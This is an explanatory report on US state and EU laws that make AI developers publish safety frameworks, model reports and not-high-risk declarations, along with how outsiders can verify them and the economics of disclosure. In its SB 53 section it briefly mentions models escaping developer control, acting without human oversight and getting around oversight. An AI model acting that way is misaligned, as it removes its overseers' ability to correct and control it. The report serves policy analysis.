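# Mandatory public disclosure of AI developers' safety self-assessments and how they are verified

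## What do the laws make AI developers publish about their own safety?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities and decide for themselves how much risk remains. The leading developers published their conclusions voluntarily for some years. California has required the largest of them to publish since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The European Union's rules include a public register of systems whose makers declare them "not high-risk". All these laws leave the first judgement of risk to the company selling the product. Whether publication makes that judgement more accurate depends on who checks it, what the checkers can see, and what the company loses if they find it wrong.

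California now requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their safety tests when they release a new model. A summary might say, for example, that the tests found the model gives no expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The developer chooses the tests, runs them on its own computers and writes the summary. Readers usually do not see the test questions, the model's answers or the scores, so they have little way to check the claim.

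A *self-assessment* is a developer's own judgement of how risky its system is and how well it manages that risk. Developers often sort models into classes, tiers or levels, on a scale set by either the law or the developer. A system's *risk classification* is the position its developer gives it on such a scale in a self-assessment. A *declaration* is a self-assessment or risk classification that a law requires the developer to publish or file with an official.

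*Misreporting* is any declaration that leaves readers with a wrong idea of the risk. Lying is the crudest way to do it, but the developer in the example could also have left out the one test in which the model gave alarming answers. It could have written only that it has "appropriate safeguards". Or it could have published an entirely accurate declaration based on a multiple-choice quiz, when the real worry is hands-on help in a laboratory.

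Developers make most of these declarations in two documents. A safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is the developer's standing account of how it measures catastrophic risks and what it will do at each level of risk. A model report, which the statutes call a "transparency report" and developers tend to call a system card, comes out with each new model and covers its tests and safeguards.

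### Four checks on a declaration

On the day a model comes out, anyone with a browser can check whether the developer has published the declaration. In the biological weapons example, the reader would look for a model report containing a summary of the tests for catastrophic risk. The check is harder when a developer updates an old model, because the Californian duty covers new models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones, and developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

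A journalist or a rival can compare the declaration with the developer's other statements without any access to the company. The developer's framework might promise that outside biologists will test every model before release, while the report on the new model mentions no outsiders. Or its sales pages might praise the model as an expert laboratory assistant, while the declaration says it has little such ability. A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements is wrong, but not which one.

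Reading a developer's framework can't confirm that the developer follows it. For example, a framework might promise that staff keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on isolated servers. An employee, an auditor whom the company lets in, or an investigator with legal powers could confirm this.

A developer can follow its framework exactly, report honestly, and still put a model in too low a risk class because its tests were weak. To check the classification, someone competent has to test the model again with enough access to draw out what it can do. Even then, two competent testers may disagree about what score amounts to expert-level help.

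### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind the state laws goes back to 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up their advice as "trust but verify". They wrote that developers had not settled on norms for what to disclose, and that outsiders knew little about training data, safety practices, testing before release or effects after release. They therefore argued that lawmakers should require developers to publish such information under clear standards set by policymakers. Better-informed customers, citizens and legislators could then hold developers to account, and developers would have a reason to compete on safety.

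Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of consumer products and energy to argue that a government can rely on an industry's expertise only if it has solid ways to independently verify the industry's safety claims and risk assessments. They named whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators as tools for doing this. They took no position on any particular bill.

The published disclosures are also meant to show legislators what to do next. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed if they wait. California's answer was to let companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the claims. Singer and Mariano-Florentino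 Cuéllar worked on both reports, so the later one describes an idea they helped originate. If the disclosures are wrong, they will also mislead legislators, who will base the next laws on them.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law made California the first state to impose broad safety and transparency duties on developers of advanced models.

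California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The law places heavier duties on any "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

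Although outsiders can often look up a company's revenue, they cannot look up how many operations went into a training run, so they may not know whether the law applies to a given model. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

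The act concerns only "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
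- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share prices. A chatbot that harmed a thousand people one at a time would also fall outside the definition, because no single incident would reach the threshold. The law therefore does not require developers to make any public declaration about such harms.

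The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, under which a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, put it into practice, keep to it and post it prominently on its website. The framework must cover ten topics. Several concern the assessment itself: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, and the use of third parties to assess the risks. Others concern the company's internal governance, security for unreleased model weights, and response to safety incidents. The developer must also explain which standards it draws on, when it updates the framework, and how it handles risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

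The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Each developer picks its own risk thresholds, so two developers could put equally dangerous models in different classes and both comply with SB 53. This is in tension with the legislature's finding, in the same act, that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary.

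The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A reader who saved the old version can see what the developer loosened, but the section doesn't require the developer to keep the old version online.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a model report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report contains mostly basic facts, such as the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The sentence about biological weapons would appear among the results. The statute requires only summaries of these items, which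 a developer can include in a longer system card.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, excluding access whose main purpose is development or evaluation. A model that a company uses only in-house therefore needs no public report, however capable it is. Instead, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, are also exempt. Starting in 2027, the public gets a yearly digest of incidents with names omitted.

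A developer may also redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can still ask for it during that time.

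### When is a false declaration unlawful?

Under SB 53, no frontier developer may say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks that its models pose or how it manages them. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it carries out and complies with its framework. Neither ban covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

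The exception protects a developer only if its claim was both honest and reasonable, so it doesn't cover an honest but careless claim or a plausible one that the developer knew was false. It is still broad for the claims that matter most. To punish a developer for the sentence about biological weapons, for example, the state would have to show that the sentence was false or misleading and that the error was material, and then answer the defence that the developer sincerely and reasonably believed its own tests. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Where experts have not agreed on how to measure a danger, a developer can more easily argue that its choice of test was reasonable.

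The duty to comply with one's own framework is probably more effective, because it has no good-faith exception. If a framework promises outside testing before every release and the developer skips it once, the developer has broken the law, whatever it believed about the risk. But developers write their own frameworks, and a vague commitment is much harder to violate than a precise one.

The statute therefore covers the four checks unevenly. Failing to publish is itself a violation, and so is failing to do what the framework promises. A contradiction between two of the developer's statements is not a violation, though it may be evidence that one of them is misleading. A wrong risk classification is unlawful only if the developer reached it dishonestly or unreasonably, or broke its framework in the process.

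Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General may sue for them. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The act does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether one misleading sentence that stays online for a year counts once or many times. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban does not face this fine.

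The act itself also gives no official the right to inspect a model or demand test data. Any investigative powers the Attorney General uses come from other law. Earlier drafts had stronger verification requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They added the good-faith exception in the same round, and also made risk assessments of internally used models confidential instead of public. Anthropic, a large developer, supported the bill, while several trade associations opposed it or asked for changes. The duty to publish was weakened least, and it is the easiest part to meet for a company that already publishes.

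### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of law, but amendments brought it close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it set broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

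The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53 nearly word for word, including the thresholds, the ten topics, the redactions and the false-statement ban with its exception. However, it requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, where SB 53 says only "approaches". This gives New York some basis for rejecting a vague framework as non-compliant. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having good reason to believe it has. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General brings the case, and private citizens have no right to sue.

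The larger difference is that New York sets up a regulatory office inside its Department of Financial Services, with large frontier developers sharing its costs. The office can write rules. It may also consider further reporting or publication duties, for example about what happened after an incident, if it decides they would benefit safety and transparency. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over what developers publish.

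New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not its safety practices. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and it can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. It cannot impose a penalty for a false claim about catastrophic risk and must rely on the Attorney General to act.

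Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026); another firm dates the signing to 7 July. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three statutes look deliberately coordinated. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports this reading, because it repeats the definitions, the ten topics and the good-faith exception almost unchanged. A developer can therefore largely write one framework for all three states.

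Illinois adds two requirements related to accuracy. Large frontier developers must put the summaries in their model reports into a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should help people compare many reports at once, but it doesn't make any single claim easier to test. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Neither of the other two states requires this.

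Most of the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts only on 1 January 2028. During 2027, developers will therefore owe Illinois a summary of assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. They should be able to use the framework they publish for California. Illinois follows New York on enforcement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with the Attorney General as sole enforcer.

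### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows providers how to meet these duties. Providers that sign the code's safety chapter write a framework and a model report, much as in California, but send the full documents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit. They publish summarised versions only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

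*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. California and the EU differ, however, in who can read the fuller text. Californian officials start with the same published framework as everyone else, while European officials start with a document that the public has not seen. The summary published in the EU gives outsiders less to check than a Californian framework does. European officials can also request more information, and under the AI Act the Commission may fine a provider that responds with incorrect or misleading information up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

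### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

Federal law could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could override all three frontier laws. On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. It would set up a national framework for advanced AI, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

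Congress then stalled. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that at the end of September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity costs. On 10 November, Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors were advising California on how to implement SB 53, and they described the federal government as still grappling with the questions it raises. Developers therefore have to plan for the current state rules, though a later Congress may replace them.

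| Law | What is public | What goes only to officials | Who may punish a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Safety framework and material changes to it; model reports with summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Attorney General: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | As in California, with the framework "in detail"; list of large developers that have filed | As in California | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million. For false company details only, the new office: $1,000 a day |
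| Illinois, SB 315 (in force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report | As in California | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports | European Commission: up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, for misleading answers to its requests |

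## How does the EU's public register of systems declared "not high-risk" work?

The state laws and the European code of practice deal with the most capable models and with catastrophes. The EU AI Act also covers more ordinary software, such as programs that help a company hire staff or a bank decide on a loan. A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A *high-risk system* is one that must meet strict requirements because of its use. A provider may conclude that its own system is not high-risk, but it must then file a declaration in a public EU database. Legislators shortened the declaration in July 2026, and the database will probably not open until the second half of 2027.

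### How a system leaves the high-risk class

Annex III of the act lists particular uses of AI in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of those uses. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, logging, data quality controls and human oversight, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the act.

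Article 6(3) lets some providers out of these duties. It covers systems in a listed area that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that these are alternatives, so one is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
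- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in people's past decisions, or departures from those patterns, and does not replace or influence their assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else will make.

A provider cannot rely on any of the conditions if its system profiles people, because the act always treats such a system as high-risk. Profiling means, as in EU data protection law, automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will work. A program that scores job applicants for suitability profiles them, so its provider cannot use Article 6(3).

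The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give little weight to human involvement, which sellers of hiring software often cite by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, three months later than planned. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission holds that a system stays high-risk even with a person in the loop, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. Such involvement can only serve as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) explains that a tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a person decides.

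In its account of the draft, the law firm Freshfields gives two examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured text into structured data, and classifying documents into predefined groups. It adds that a provider can keep part of a high-risk product outside the rules only if that part is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

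### What the provider posts

Suppose a company sells a filing program for job applications. The program copies each applicant's details into a standard form and puts the application in a folder for the right vacancy. Recruiters then read every application. The company argues, probably correctly, that this is a narrow procedural task that does not affect who gets an interview. The program handles personal data but does not evaluate applicants, so it does no profiling.

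Under Article 6(4), the company must write down this assessment before it sells the program, and must hand it over if a national authority asks. The public has no right to see it. The European Commission's *Article 49*, from its online edition of the amended act, contains the duty to register. Before the sale, the company must enter both itself and the program in the EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the required entries in its Section B, and the company might fill them in like this:

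| Entry in Section B | What the company posts |
|---|---|
| Provider, its representative and anyone filing for it | Names, addresses and contact details |
| Trade name and reference | The product's name and version |
| Intended purpose | "Sorts job applications into categories set by the employer" |
| Condition relied on under Article 6(3) | Narrow procedural task |
| Status | On the market |
| Summary of the grounds (deleted in 2026) | Nothing |
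| Member states where the system is available (deleted in 2026) | Nothing |

A company that registers a system concedes that the system is meant for a use on the Annex III list, because a provider that thinks its system falls outside the list does not have to register it. The entry also gives a contact and the company's legal argument for declaring the system not high-risk. It contains almost nothing about how the system works or who uses it.

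Suppose a competitor sells a grading program that sorts applications into "strong", "possible" and "weak", and recruiters rarely open the "weak" folder. This is profiling, so the program is high-risk. But the competitor could copy the filing company's entry word for word, changing only the names, because its program also sorts applications into categories set by the employer. Readers of the register could not tell the two products apart.

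The register gives less information about systems declared not high-risk than about high-risk ones, although the classification of the former is more open to doubt. If the grading program were correctly registered as high-risk, Section A of the annex would require its entry to describe the data it uses and its operating logic, list the member states where it is available, and normally include the instructions for use. Public bodies must also register their own use of a high-risk system, with a summary of its effects on fundamental rights. They have no such duty for a system whose provider has declared it not high-risk, so a city council could use the grading program without appearing in the database.

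The European Commission runs the database. The Commission's *Article 71* requires most of it to be open to the public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher should be able to compare thousands of entries at once. The main exception is for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which providers register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under Article 49, these entries also omit the condition the provider relies on to declare the system not high-risk, so even an official with access would have to ask for the written assessment to see it.

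High-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, go into national registers instead of the EU database. The paragraph on systems declared not high-risk contains no such exception, so on its wording, providers of those systems in critical infrastructure should still file in the EU database.

### How an authority overrules the provider

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out how they re-examine a provider's classification of a system. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk must evaluate it against the conditions of Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. The authority may use the register to decide what to check. It can also ask for the provider's written assessment, which may supply the reason for a full evaluation.

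A rejected applicant might complain to the Austrian authority about the grading program. Officials would ask for the assessment, look at the program and find the "weak" folder. They would order the competitor to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. If the program is in use outside Austria, they would also have to tell the Commission and the other member states. The competitor would have to correct the program everywhere in the EU. If it missed the deadline, it would face a fine, and the authority could restrict the program or take it off the market.

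If the competitor meets the deadline, it normally pays no fine for the wrong classification unless the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. The authority has to prove the competitor's purpose as well as its mistake. An internal email advising staff to call the grades "categories" to avoid the rules would prove that purpose, but a bland written assessment that lawyers drafted and managers sincerely believed probably would not.

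Article 80 is more lenient than California's SB 53, which can penalise an honest but careless claim. It gives a careless provider a chance to correct its classification before facing a penalty. A provider that is unsure can therefore declare its system not high-risk and wait to see whether an authority objects.

Article 99 of the act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main obligations. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For small companies, each maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms.

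The fine for misleading information fits a false register entry poorly, because the provider files the entry on its own initiative and not in reply to a request. The competitor would risk that fine only when officials asked it for the written assessment. The list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum includes failing to register a high-risk system but not failing to register a system declared not high-risk, so each member state's own law seems to set the penalty for the second.

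The Commission's AI Office, rather than the national authorities, oversees some systems. With some exceptions, these are systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The law leaves no such gap for these systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can impose the €15 million or 3 per cent fine for breaking any applicable provision of the act, and the amendment also gave it detailed inspection powers.

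### The attempt to abolish the register entries

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for systems declared not high-risk, as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act called the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request.

The European Commission argued for the change on grounds of cost, estimating in its answers to common questions that its AI proposals as a whole would reduce compliance costs for businesses throughout the EU. It described this part as "reducing the registration burden", although the proposal would remove the duty to register altogether. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry largely welcomed the change, while campaign groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole in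 enforcement.

The proposal to abolish the entry probably offered providers only a small saving. Most of the work is deciding whether the system meets Article 6(3) and writing down why, which the proposal still required. After that, the provider only has to copy a few facts into a form and keep them current. A company with hundreds of small products would save more, but it would still have to assess each of them.

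European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and eight other organisations made the opposing case in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They argued that without registration, the only record of a provider's decision would be an internal document. Authorities could in theory ask for this document, but they might not know which providers had exempted themselves. This argument is hard to answer, because an authority cannot request the assessment of a grading program it has never heard of, and rejected applicants may not know that a program graded them.

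Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise on 7 May 2026. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July. The regulation keeps the registration requirement, which its preamble calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deletes points 7 and 9 of Section B, which had required a short summary of the provider's grounds for declaring a system not high-risk and a list of the member states where the system is available.

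The legislators justified the cut as more proportionate, arguing that these systems do not pose a significant risk, that providers must still document their assessments, and that authorities can still request them. The first reason is circular. The act treats the systems as low-risk because their providers have classified them that way, and the register is meant to let others question that classification.

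EDRi and its partners welcomed that the register survived but objected to the deletions. They expected that advocates would struggle to track a system across member states, and that researchers, regulators and affected people would find it harder to judge whether companies were classifying their systems correctly. They said the amended entry lacked the reasons for a provider's self-exemption. This slightly overstates the loss, because the entry still includes the condition the provider relied on. But "narrow procedural task" is a legal category, and it gives readers none of the facts that would show whether the program belongs in it.

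Providers could easily have supplied the list of member states, since a company normally knows where it sells its products. Providers of high-risk systems must still supply it. Without the list, an Austrian official who finds the grading program in the register can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells it in Austria, and has to ask the company.

How much the summary of grounds would have helped is less certain, because the annex asked only for a short summary and set no standard of detail. Many providers might have written that their system "performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions", which only restates the condition they claimed to meet. Others would have given facts, and a false statement of fact is much easier to expose than a misapplied legal label.

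### What outsiders can still check

The simplest of the four checks is whether the provider has published a declaration at all. Once the register opens, a journalist will be able to search for the grading program by its trade name. If it isn't there, the competitor may have broken the law, or it may have decided that its product is a general document sorter with no connection to recruitment, in which case it has no duty to register, or it may have started selling the program before the duty applied. The journalist would need to know which explanation is true before accusing the company.

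Comparing the entry with the provider's other statements is more promising. This comparison is legally relevant because the act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the provider writes in its instructions and sales materials. If the competitor registers a "narrow procedural task" but advertises on its website that the system will "find your best candidates in seconds", the website is evidence about the classification. Outsiders can make this comparison without the summary of grounds.

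The summary would have given them more to compare. For the filing program, the company might have written, "The program does not score or rank applicants, and recruiters see every application." The competitor would have had to make the same claim to use the same defence, and a screenshot of the "weak" folder would have disproved it. Under the amended rules, the competitor can give only a vague purpose and a legal label, and a critic has to argue about how both apply to the product.

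The entry contains hardly any promises about the provider's conduct, so there is little to hold the provider to. An employer that uses the program can see whether it does more than the registered purpose suggests, but job applicants usually can't. An employee of a customer could have confirmed or denied the promise in the example, that recruiters see every application.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the risk classification is right, but they would need much less information to do so than in the Californian case. An expert checking a claim about biological weapons has to test what a model can do, whereas a lawyer classifying a hiring program mainly needs to know what it does with an application and what the recruiter sees. A few accurate sentences in the register could have been enough for an informed opinion. An authority can still get those facts from the written assessment, but the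 public has to rely on other sources.

### When does the duty to register begin?

The amendment left unclear when the duty to register begins. Regulation 2026/1744 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain Article 6 and the high-risk requirements, until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas. It does not postpone Section 5 of the same chapter, which contains the duty to register in Article 49. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date from which the act applies.

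On a literal reading, the duty to register has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital policy changes, describes registration under Article 49 as formally applicable from that date. But Article 49(2) covers providers that have concluded their system is not high-risk "according to Article 6(3)", and Article 6(3) does not apply until December 2027. A provider could reasonably argue that it cannot yet reach a conclusion under a rule that does not yet apply.

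For now the question has little practical importance, because the register is not operating. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported for Euractiv on 28 July that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. Henning also noted that the legislators had not postponed the separate article on registration, which could mean that companies still had to register by 2 August 2026. They had nowhere to register, so an authority would find it hard to justify punishing them. The amendment also did not postpone Article 71, which requires the Commission to set up the database, so the Commission is arguably late.

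Article 80 has a similar problem. Its chapter comes later in the Act and was not postponed by the amendment, but it relies on provisions that were. Under Article 80, authorities test a system against Article 6(3) and can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. Neither Article 6(3) nor those requirements apply to hiring software before 2 December 2027, so authorities have little to enforce until then.

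Older products may stay outside the rules for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the act covers a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi and its partners warned that this exemption encourages providers to launch before the deadline. If the competitor starts selling its grading program to private employers in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements, even if an authority later finds that the program was wrongly classified.

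## When does misreporting pay, and what does publication change?

A company that sells a program for grading job applicants can save a lot of money by registering it as a document sorter. A public register will deter the company only if it expects to be caught and penalized. Most AI declarations do not meet the conditions for economists' argument that sellers reveal even bad news about their products because buyers punish silence. Accurate reporting therefore depends heavily on who can catch a misreport and what the developer then loses.

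### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose five developers have safety grades of 1 (the worst), 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can either publish proof of its grade or keep quiet, and customers pay more for a higher grade. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, which is 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 then do better by publishing. The average among the silent developers falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes. Only the developer with a 1 is still silent, so customers can infer its grade. Economists call this *unravelling*.

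Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more he sells. He may conceal any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he may not say anything false. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives assumes that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

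The argument applies to vague statements as well as silence. In Milgrom's example, a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer infers that it does not exceed the standard by much. A reader who followed this reasoning would take "appropriate safeguards" in a model report to mean the weakest safeguards that anyone could call appropriate.

The proof needs strong conditions. Something has to stop the salesman from lying, such as a product demonstration or a law against false advertising. The buyer must also be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledges is an extreme assumption. The proof also assumes that reporting costs nothing, that every buyer prefers higher quality, and that buyers know the salesman has the data.

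Readers of a model report cannot verify that the developer has listed all its tests. A result may be missing because it is alarming, because the developer never ran the test, or because the developer fears that the details would help someone build a weapon. The last two reasons also apply to honest developers, so readers can't treat every missing result as proof of an alarming one. Readers also want different things from a model, since a security firm may look for hacking skills that a hospital would rather avoid.

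In some markets, the best sellers disclose less about their quality than some lower-rated competitors. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites a study by Benjamin Bederson and colleagues in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones did so to distinguish themselves from worse ones. Presumably a famous school gains little by repeating what applicants already know. A leading AI developer might likewise rely on its reputation and say little about safety, in which case a reader who took its silence as a sign of poor safety would be wrong.

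### Do people actually punish silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game that met most of its conditions. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver or stay silent. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If the argument held, senders would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender stayed silent.

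Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Those who expected receivers to guess generously withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Staying silent about a low number was therefore sensible for a sender who understood the other players.

The finding probably understates the problem for AI, because AI developers' customers get very little feedback. In the game, the sender always knew the number, and a receiver could learn it after guessing wrongly. A company that buys a model without a published test for some danger may never learn what the test would have found.

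Evidence from real AI models supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Almost all the models had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 75 per cent of the 500 had fields specifically about safety. The number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many safety-related keywords a card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models contained many such keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

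Poorly documented models were not less popular, which suggests that users don't punish developers for saying nothing about safety. But keywords are a crude measure of documentation, and many people who download a free model may not care about its safety documentation. Chae and colleagues also read the safety sections. Many relied on general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the developer tested it or when its safeguards failed. Users of these models seem to accept vague warnings as readily as no safety information at all.

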